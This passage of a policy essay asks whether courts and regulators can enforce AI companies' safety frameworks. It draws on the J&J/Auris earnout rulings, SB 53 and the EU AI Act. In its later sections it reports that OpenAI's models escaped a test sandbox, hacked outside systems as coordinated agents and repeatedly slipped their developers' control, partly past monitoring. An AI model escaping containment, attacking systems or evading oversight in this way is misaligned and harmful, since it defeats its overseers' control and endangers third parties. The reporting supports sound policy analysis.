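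The third part of the clause made this exchange especially important. Earnout contracts more often forbid only actions the buyer takes with the intent of avoiding payment. In *Lazard v. Qinetiq*, a 2015 Delaware case, the sellers had to prove that the buyer was motivated at least in part by that intent. Under the Auris contract, it was enough that J&J had taken the cost of the payments into account. The Auris wording is better suited to the problem of motivated reinterpretation, because people who favour their own side often don't intend to cheat anyone.

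J&J said it had spent more than $2.25 billion on the Auris programme between 2019 and 2022, far more than on Velys. But that total included $112 million for Verb and for research on surgical instruments, $90 million for buying the rest of Verb, and $89 million in legal fees, some of them for this lawsuit. J&J spent a third of the money after it had abandoned iPlatform. An AI company that cites its total spending on safety is offering similar evidence, and a judge would want to know what the money bought.

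J&J also blamed technical faults in the robot. But when it wrote the milestones down to zero in April 2020, booking a profit of $983.6 million, it attributed the change in an internal memo to the FDA's revised approval process. J&J began searching old files for design flaws only after the sellers sued that October. Will thought this looked like "tactical backfilling" and gave more weight to what J&J's managers had written before the lawsuit.

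The same efforts clause did not help the sellers on two Monarch milestones, where Will found no breach. One depended on a J&J catheter for destroying lung tissue, which stalled at the FDA after a patient died in a study. J&J tried and failed to persuade the regulator that the study did not need special permission. The sellers argued that J&J should have started a new trial immediately, but Will found its approach a reasonable attempt at the quickest route. On the other milestone, the Monarch team was 15% short of staff while J&J concentrated on a different use of the robot, but that use had to be cleared before the one the milestone required. A company could therefore fail, and even choose badly, without breaking its promise, provided it was really trying to reach the goal.

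She awarded the sellers just over $1 billion, including interest. She used the odds the two sides had given each milestone before signing to value payments that might never have come due even with proper effort. J&J had given the first iPlatform milestone an 85% chance and the later ones 75%, which made it hard to argue afterward that the robot had been hopeless.

### What changed on appeal

On January 12, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision in an opinion by Justice Abigail LeGrow. J&J did not contest most of the facts but argued that the ten factors qualified the whole promise, so that a concern about profit or competition could outweigh the duty to pursue a milestone.

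LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, rejected this reading because it would have let the factors cancel the promise. If any business reason could justify treating iPlatform worse than Velys, the word "priority" would have no effect. The ban on considering the cost of the payments would also be pointless, since avoiding them is always profitable. The factors let J&J choose among reasonable routes to a milestone, as it had with Monarch, but not sacrifice the milestone to some other goal.

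J&J did win on the first iPlatform milestone, worth $400 million. The contract required 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Four months after the sale, the FDA said that new surgical robots would have to use the De Novo route instead, which is for devices with no such equivalent.

At trial, Will had relied on the implied covenant of good faith, a duty that American law reads into every contract and that resembles the good faith states owe each other under treaties. She used it to fill a gap in the contract, holding that J&J should have pursued De Novo approval instead. LeGrow found no gap, because the parties had repeatedly written "510(k)" and could have added "or any successor". The FDA had announced before they signed that it was rethinking the process, so the risk of a change was foreseeable even if it seemed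 small.

The later milestones survived because the robot could have received its first approval through De Novo and then served as its own precedent for 510(k) clearances. After the recalculation, the final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

The sellers therefore won hundreds of millions of dollars under the vague term, even though the precise one failed them. "510(k)" set a clear requirement, but it became useless when the regulator changed its process. "Priority" had no exact meaning, but a judge could apply it using a written record and a product for comparison. Safety promises that name a particular test run the same risk as the 510(k) milestone. If the test becomes obsolete or its makers replace it, a court may well refuse to extend the promise to the next test.

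### Looking inward or outward for a standard

Lawyers call a clause like J&J's inward-facing because it measures a company against its own practice, whereas an outward-facing clause measures it against what similar companies would do. LeGrow notes that an inward-facing clause usually suits the buyer, because the buyer can point to its own habits, however modest. It can suit the seller better if the buyer is an industry leader and the contract refers to the buyer's most important products.

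The buyer won *Himawan v. Cephalon*, a case with an outward-facing clause, four months before Will's ruling. The drug company Cephalon had bought a small developer of an antibody that its owners hoped would treat a form of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. Cephalon had complete discretion over the drug, except that it had to use commercially reasonable efforts. The contract defined these as the efforts that "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" would make, taking into account the work and cost involved.

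The antibody reached the market for asthma, but Cephalon and its later owner, Teva, stopped developing it for the oesophageal disease. The sellers pointed out that other drug companies were working on treatments for that disease. The judge, Sam Glasscock, was not persuaded that a company in the buyer's position would have continued with this particular drug, and he ruled for the buyer in April 2024.

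The two yardsticks require different evidence. With an inward-facing clause, the person suing needs the company's records on a comparable project, which a court can order the company to produce. But a comparable project can be hard to find. In *Banas v. Volcano*, a 2014 case about another medical device company, nobody identified an adequate one. J&J had one, and the sellers' case would have been much harder without it.

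Under an outward-facing clause, other companies hold the evidence. The person suing has to find firms that are similar enough, learn how they make decisions and account for every difference in their products, finances and appetite for risk. Some plaintiffs never get that far. Will mentions *Neurvana Medical v. Balt*, in which a Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2020 because the seller had not named any comparable companies.

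A clause that measures a company against similar companies can still catch one that stops for unusual reasons. On September 5, 2024, the day after Will's decision, another Delaware judge ruled against the drug company Alexion. Fried Frank's *M&A/PE Quarterly, September 2024* (2024) describes both rulings as findings that buyers had breached their efforts clauses. Alexion's contract referred to what similar drug companies typically do. Alexion had dropped a drug after AstraZeneca took it over and began looking for merger savings, which would not have been available to a typical company.

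If every leading AI company tests in a hurry, each can meet an outward-facing standard by showing that it did as much as its peers. Meta and OpenAI already invite this comparison in their frameworks. An outward-facing promise would need a better reference group than a few companies racing each other, perhaps industries such as aviation or nuclear power, though a court would then face long arguments about whether the comparison was fair.

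An inward-facing promise might work better. An AI company could commit to treat the safety testing of a new model as it treats its most important product launches. A judge could then compare the staff, computing power and deadlines given to each, and how often one gave way to the other. Companies have these records but are reluctant to share them. Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, which is the kind of comparison an inward-facing clause requires.

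### How far a company may favour its own profits

A promise of effort rarely obliges a company to ruin itself. The classic American case on this limit is *Bloor v. Falstaff*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1979. The brewer Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus a six-year royalty of 50 cents on each barrel sold, and had promised to use its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales".

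In 1975 the businessman Paul Kalmanovitz took control of Falstaff, which was losing money. He cut Ballantine's advertising from about $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed distribution centres. Falstaff's finances recovered, but Ballantine's sales collapsed and the royalties fell as a result.

Judge Henry Friendly agreed that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine's sake and could give reasonable weight to its own interests. But Falstaff had promised to use its best efforts to keep Ballantine's sales volume high, and Kalmanovitz cared only about profit, which he pursued without fairly considering the effect on those sales. A company that makes this kind of promise must therefore sometimes accept lower profits, though not ruinous losses.

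Friendly also held that the plaintiff did not have to identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. The plaintiff only had to show that Falstaff had been content to let Ballantine's sales plummet as long as that suited its overall profits. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without a financial catastrophe, and it failed to prove this.

*Williams v. Energy Transfer* shifts the burden of proof at a later stage. Energy Transfer agreed to buy Williams in 2015, then regretted the price as energy markets fell. The deal could close only if Energy Transfer's law firm, Latham & Watkins, gave an opinion that one part of the deal should be free of tax. Latham said it could not give that opinion, and the merger collapsed. Williams argued that Energy Transfer had not tried hard enough to get it.

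The Delaware Supreme Court held that Energy Transfer's promise of effort required it to act, not merely to avoid obstructing the deal. If Williams could prove a breach, Energy Transfer would have to show that the breach had not materially contributed to the deal's failure. Williams still lost, because a majority concluded from the trial judge's findings that Latham would have refused to give the opinion whatever Energy Transfer did. Chief Justice Leo Strine dissented.

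These rules matter because the side with the records can usually win if the other side has to prove everything. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on who had to prove what. Ordinary contract law would place the burden on OpenAI's critics first, since whoever sues must prove a breach. Under *Bloor*, the burden might shift to OpenAI if the critics could first show that it had been indifferent to its promise. *Williams* would help the critics only after they had proved a breach. If a model then caused harm, OpenAI would have to show that its missing safeguards had not contributed.

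### Reading a safety framework as if it were a contract

Delaware judges read a contract as an objective, reasonable third party would understand it, and give priority to its text. If someone could bring such a case against OpenAI over its cybersecurity clause, and the wording were clear, what the company had privately meant by it would not count. If the judge found the wording ambiguous, other evidence could come in, and the critics could demand the drafts and minutes that outsiders have never seen.

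A judge would also avoid a reading that made part of the text redundant, as the Delaware Supreme Court did when it interpreted "priority". That would count against OpenAI's reading, which makes the misalignment requirement in the cybersecurity row nearly redundant. But OpenAI could cite the first iPlatform milestone, because courts hold people to what they wrote and the framework does not expressly require the company to prove a lack of autonomy before large-scale internal deployment.

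The ten factors resemble the exceptions that companies write into their frameworks, such as the one xAI attached to its 50% limit on dishonesty. A judge who followed LeGrow's reasoning would probably let xAI use that exception in unusual cases, such as a release to trusted parties only, but not for a coding model on general sale, because the limit would then have little practical effect.

The final difficulty is the remedy. The sellers of Auris sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment more than five years later, long after J&J had shelved the robot. Money could make up for a missed payment, but it would be a poor substitute for safeguards on a dangerous model. A court could act in time only if someone persuaded it to stop the release before trial, which judges do sparingly.

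### Pledges with nobody on the other side

A court can decide whether a commitment was kept only if someone is entitled to sue over it, and a public safety pledge usually has no contracting party. A contract needs an exchange: Auris's owners gave up their company in return for J&J's promise, but a member of the public who reads a safety framework gives the AI company nothing for it.

American law has a partial substitute called promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because an AI company had promised to pause at a certain threshold might bring such a claim. The engineer would have to show that the change of policy caused a loss and that the promise was definite enough to rely on, although most frameworks allow the company to revise them.

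Investors are better placed because securities law lets them sue over false or misleading statements that affect the value of their shares, even if no contract contains the promise. However, courts often dismiss vague assurances as puffery, meaning statements too general for any sensible person to rely on.

In *Singh v. Cigna*, shareholders sued a health insurer that had said it had established policies and procedures to comply with the law, and whose code of ethics stressed the importance of employees acting with integrity. In 2016 the government had barred Cigna from enrolling new members in its Medicare plans (publicly funded insurance for older people) because of serious compliance failures. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2019, calling the statements in the code "a textbook example of puffery". Courts would probably take the same view of a company's statement that it takes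 AI safety seriously and has processes to manage the risks.

In the Auris litigation, the word "priority" carried no legal weight as sales talk but a great deal in the contract, which attached a standard to it. During the negotiations, J&J's executives had told Auris that iPlatform was a "priority" and that Auris could draw on J&J's "global candy store" of resources. The sellers claimed that this was fraud. Vice Chancellor Will dismissed most such talk as puffery, and noted that whether J&J had treated iPlatform as a priority under the contract was a separate question.

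One statement from the same negotiations did amount to fraud. Gorsky had told Moll that the $100 million milestone for treating lung tissue with Monarch was so certain that J&J regarded it as part of the up-front price. J&J already knew that a patient in the study of its catheter had died and that the FDA was investigating, and it told Auris only after the sale had closed. The statement was partly a prediction, but J&J had withheld a specific fact that made the prediction unreliable.

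An AI company takes a similar risk if it describes particular tests or safeguards as working while its staff know of a serious fault. California's SB 53 adds a penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Judges don't always treat statements about safety as puffery, either. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia allowed investors to sue the coal company Massey Energy, two years after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers. Massey had stressed its commitment to safety and published favourable accident rates. The investors said the rates were false and pointed to a record of violations at odds with what the company had told them. A general assurance is easier to challenge when a company repeats it and backs it with figures.

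This gives companies a reason to keep public pledges vague, since vaguer pledges are safer in court, and lawyers who review a company's safety framework will probably tell it so. In a negotiated contract, by contrast, the other side can refuse to sign until the contract sets a standard for the vague term. Large customers, insurers and governments that buy AI systems could likewise write a company's safety promises into their own contracts, along with a comparator and a right to see the records. A customer would then have standing to sue, which the public lacks, but might prefer a discount to a lawsuit.

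### Musk v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's founding promises in court came from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. OpenAI stated in its certificate of incorporation that its technology would benefit the public, that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and that it existed for nobody's private gain. It later built a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars and kept its most advanced models closed.

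Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 for breach of what he called the "Founding Agreement". OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. There was no single signed document, and Musk relied on the certificate and on emails between the founders. He dropped that case in June and filed another in federal court in August, which relied more on the argument that he had given the money for a charitable purpose.

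A court that reached the meaning of the promises would have had to interpret vague wording. "Seek to" promises only an effort. "When applicable" could mean whenever a release is possible, safe or in the organisation's interest. OpenAI could say that it had learned that publishing powerful models was dangerous, and that a charity needs money to compete. Musk could answer that this reasoning would allow any amount of private profit. He was not a neutral party, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

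In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict provides no interpretation of the founding promises to guide another case, because juries, unlike Will and LeGrow, do not publish reasons. OpenAI had also argued that Musk sued too late, a defence that can defeat a claim without anyone deciding what the promises meant.

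The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had more influence over OpenAI's change of structure. They allowed it in October 2025 after negotiating conditions, some about safety. The law already gave them authority over the charity's assets, so they didn't need a donation or a founding agreement to get a hearing.

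## California and the EU: public enforcers of rules that companies write

Since 2026, officials in California and the European Union have had authority over AI safety frameworks similar to what attorneys general have over charities. Companies still write most of the content, but these officials can now take action against a company that fails to follow its own framework.

### What SB 53 requires

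AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the whole statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal deployment.

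The law sets no minimum standard for most of this. A company must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but it decides what counts as adequate.

Large developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, summarizing the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Google published a model card 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would probably be a violation today. Google could again argue that the release was "experimental", because the law exempts releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That argument would be hard to defend for a free product open to hundreds of millions of people.

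A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, neither of which needs approval. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have been lawful under this rule as long as the company gave a reason.

Two other provisions help an enforcer get evidence. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report violations to the attorney general. If an employee shows that their report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done so anyway.

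### When a company calls its own wording ambiguous

If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex went to court, a judge would first have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February 2026. It was almost certainly the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly designated a framework under the law before May, but when Nolan reported the accusation, the company defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not object that the law applied to another document. That objection would have been risky, because OpenAI would then have had to point to another framework it had published by January 1.

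Next, the judge would decide what the disputed clause required. Nothing in SB 53 gives the company's interpretation special weight. OpenAI could argue that courts usually read penalty provisions narrowly, so that people have fair warning of what is forbidden. But OpenAI wrote the clause, so it could not easily claim that it had no warning, and contract law often resolves ambiguity against the drafter.

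If the judge preferred the critics' reading, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse the breach. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it and whether the company follows its framework, unless the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". That exception does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework. An honest mistake about the wording could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

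The exception matters more for OpenAI's public assurance that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. If its reading was wrong, so was the assurance, and the exception would apply only if OpenAI had made the assurance in good faith and it was reasonable. People who have sincerely convinced themselves of a convenient reading act in good faith but can still fail the reasonableness test, which resembles the one the International Court of Justice applied to Japan's whaling. OpenAI could cite the phrase "in conjunction with" in its table, while the attorney general could respond that the company had no robust test for autonomy. The ambiguous wording would probably protect the statement, even if it did not excuse the conduct.

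The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The statute does not specify whether releasing one model without the required safeguards counts as a single violation or as a new violation each day. Gallagher notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, so a single maximum fine would be less than a seven-hundred-thousandth of its value.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project could publish its accusation but could not take it to court, and no public enforcement action has followed. OpenAI has therefore been able to keep using its own interpretation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little: a company picks its own safety plan, describes it honestly and can change it when it wants to.

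### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic had already made it harder for this kind of dispute to arise over its own policy by giving the state a different document from the one it presents as its main safety policy. OpenAI did the same three months after the accusation.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law and other regulations, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Readers could reasonably have expected the Responsible Scaling Policy to become binding. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other companies already followed, and gave that policy as its example.

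The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets capability tiers for each. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding mitigations to the tiers. The announcement praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause and gave reasons, but SB 53 did not require it to give any because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

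OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, and the two documents overlap enough to compare directly.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
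| Highest cybersecurity level | "Critical", with two alternative definitions | "Tier 3", with the same two definitions almost word for word |
| Effect on development | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls | No express halt |
| Effect on release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" it |
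| Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Listed for models rated High in cybersecurity | No specific requirement |

So OpenAI moved the threshold into the legal document without the halt. The nearest counterpart to the halt is a sentence providing that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if its remaining risk is within acceptable levels. A strict reader could infer that OpenAI may not continue developing a model whose risk is above those levels. But the express prohibition mentions only deployment, and OpenAI could fairly argue that it would have stated a ban on development expressly too.

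The document does not define "acceptable" either. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, meaning those that bring the risk to acceptable levels, but it judges whether to accept a risk partly by whether the safeguards are sufficient, so each standard depends on the other. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, the halt clause was in a document that SB 53 did not require it to follow. California could still have acted if OpenAI had made misleading statements about the pause, because the ban on such statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, including statements about a voluntary policy. A prosecutor might also argue that the legal framework incorporates parts of the voluntary one, since it refers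 readers there for details of who approves a release, but that is a weak basis for enforcing the halt.

OpenAI may have needed to justify changing documents. If the Preparedness Framework was the legal text until May, replacing it with one that does not expressly provide for a halt looks like a material modification. OpenAI announced the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law, and the introduction sets out how the two documents differ. An official would have to decide whether those statements count as a justification for leaving out the halt.

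### Why a company might want two documents

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for the split. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below the level of harm that OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework addresses. The EU's code also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. OpenAI needed a text that covered these additional risks. It had also written to California's governor in 2025, asking him to align the state's rules with the European ones and warning against duplication (OpenAI, 2025).

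Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to describe what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. A company that could be fined over any sentence in its policy will let its lawyers remove the ambitious ones. With a separate voluntary policy, it can publish an ambitious plan, miss part of it and say so without confessing to an offence. Karnofsky similarly argues against the promise to pause on the grounds that people are more candid when candour carries less risk for them.

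Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the law is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones. She agrees that politicians should not write technical standards, but she thinks companies should not write their own either. She argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She prefers the American accounting model, in which an independent board writes the rules for companies' accounts and a federal regulator supervises the board.

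The criticism is stronger on this point. SB 53 penalizes a company that breaks a strict framework but not one that follows a loose framework, which gives companies an incentive to write loose ones. The defence explains why the voluntary policy should stay voluntary, but not why the legal document has to be so much weaker. For example, it does not explain why OpenAI could not have included a commitment to halt under narrower conditions.

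Still, the legal framework contains at least one useful commitment. OpenAI promises to write down, before it releases a model, why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. If OpenAI does this carefully, a state investigator can compare its conduct with the interpretation of acceptable risk that it recorded in advance, though the public may never see that reasoning.

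### Whether the Hugging Face breach fell under SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, which must be death or injury for two of them and a catastrophe for the third. The Hugging Face breach apparently hurt nobody and caused much less than $1 billion in damage.

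The fourth kind is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

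The breach might still have been reportable, if exploiting a hidden flaw to leave a sandbox (a closed test environment) counts as deception. OpenAI could answer that getting past a security barrier is not the same as deceiving anyone. The statute's wording is therefore also open to interpretation, and the developer interprets it first when deciding whether to report. The office keeps incident reports confidential, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised totals. OpenAI did disclose the breach, and told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

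Investigators could also examine the framework itself. In a passage of its legal framework on protecting its models from theft, OpenAI states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that the models have limited routes out. The test fit that description, but the models got out through a flaw in the one internal service they could reach. The framework does not guarantee that the sandbox will contain the models.

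The nearby statement that "environments are continuously monitored" is more awkward for OpenAI, which learned of the attack days later and has acknowledged gaps in its monitoring at the time. The company could reply that the statement is about guarding the models from intruders, not about watching what the models do. A judge would have to decide which environments the statement covers.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI controls company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting large developers from smaller rivals, though he thought they might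 be necessary. The proposal would leave less to interpretation, since the statute would contain the duty to monitor and a company could not remove it by publishing a new framework.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong. The governor had vetoed his earlier, tougher bill, and Wiener said he had worked hard to produce one the governor would sign.

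### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The inquiry had become a court case, and the court had not ruled by early December.

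California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of coordinated AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while experimenting with its models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet tested these claims.

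The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law has advantages for the state. A misleading statement can violate it if the public is likely to be deceived, even if the company believed the statement, so OpenAI would not have SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The court can also order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework.

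The penalties can also be larger. Unfair competition law caps them at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, much of it under this law.

OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments are also specific enough that a court may not dismiss them as puffery. But part of the case still depends on what "adequately" means. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release on the suit, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of lacking the safeguards needed to "adequately protect the public". A judge would decide what that required, instead of OpenAI.

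Even the state has had trouble getting evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted text for five years, but that would help only with documents OpenAI published under the law.

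Bonta also has authority over OpenAI under the agreement that let it restructure, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, dated October 27, 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the memorandum and a parallel statement from Delaware's attorney general. The group says the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

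This agreement comes closer than any safety framework to a promise made to another party. The state dropped its objection to the restructuring in return, and OpenAI cannot change the terms alone. The agreement also restricts the motives for a decision, much like the Auris contract, which barred Johnson & Johnson from considering the cost of the earnout. The mission is extremely vague, but a message showing that directors weighed investors' interests in a decision about testing would be evidence of a breach whatever the mission means.

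The memorandum gives Bonta a continuing role in overseeing OpenAI, but it is not the stated legal basis of the lawsuit. When his office announced the subpoena, it said it was investigating incidents caused by OpenAI's models and monitoring more broadly whether the industry was complying with California law.

Private groups are trying a similar route. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are asking for a court order rather than penalties, which only public officials can collect under that law. They will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. If they can, advocacy groups will have a way to sue that SB 53 does not give them.

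New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, with permanent staff to read the frameworks. Congress could pass a law that overrides both states' laws. Gallagher reports that the White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

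### Who decides what is "acceptable" in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their most powerful models and to give those models an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

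The Code uses "appropriate" throughout, for mitigations, safety margins and risk tiers, and its glossary defines the word. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Under this definition, a company can't defend a measure as appropriate because it was convenient or because competitors did no more, but hard cases remain unsettled.

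By contrast, each company sets its own criteria for what counts as "acceptable" risk, justifies them in its framework, and applies them with a safety margin. It commits to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so the company makes the first determination. This commitment is the Code's counterpart to OpenAI's halt clause, and it expressly covers development, which OpenAI's own legal framework does not.

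Unlike a voluntary policy, the EU rules let the Commission reject the company's answer. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access...* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine negligent as well as deliberate breaches, so an honest but careless reading of the rules is no defence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

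Gallagher cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. Three percent of that would be about $600 million, or about 600 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

The Commission also sees more than the public does. OpenAI describes its governance framework as only a "publicly available summary" of the safety framework it keeps for the EU, and signatories have to give the Commission the full version. An outside critic may find no definition of "acceptable" while the Commission has the criteria and the justification. Everyone else therefore depends on the Commission's judgment, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment depended on METR's.

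The first cases may come soon. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two as soon as that month. At that point the investigations were only reported plans, and the Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

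Some lawyers think the testing may fall entirely outside the AI Act, which exempts research. OpenAI's breach involved both an unreleased model and one on sale, so the exemption might cover only part of the incident. The breach also happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied since August 2025. An investigation would have to address both points before anyone decided whether the risks had been acceptable.

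## Auditors paid by the audited: Facebook's privacy assessor and the Gujarat experiment

A regulator that wins a case against a company rarely has the staff to check whether the company then keeps its word, so it often makes the company hire an outside assessor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required this of Facebook in 2012. The assessor approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period when, the FTC later alleged, Facebook was violating the agency's order. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how such approvals come about. Both cases are relevant to proposals to send auditors into AI companies.

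### Facebook's promise in 2012

The FTC had accused Facebook of deceiving its users. People could restrict their profiles to "Only Friends", for example, but any app that one of those friends used could still read them. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* reproduces the settlement order.

Parts of the order were specific. Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected users' information, and it needed a user's express consent before sharing that information more widely than the user's settings allowed. But the central duty was open-ended, requiring Facebook to maintain a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information, with controls "appropriate" to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.

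Every two years for twenty years, an independent professional had to assess Facebook's privacy programme. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to an FTC official's approval. The assessor had to describe the controls, explain why they were appropriate, and certify that they worked with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy. Reasonable assurance is an auditors' term for high but not absolute confidence, so a later leak would not in itself prove the certificate wrong.

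Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and had to hand them over if the agency asked.

### What the assessor tested

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. Using a phrase from the order, PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's controls had operated with "sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years ending February 11, 2017.

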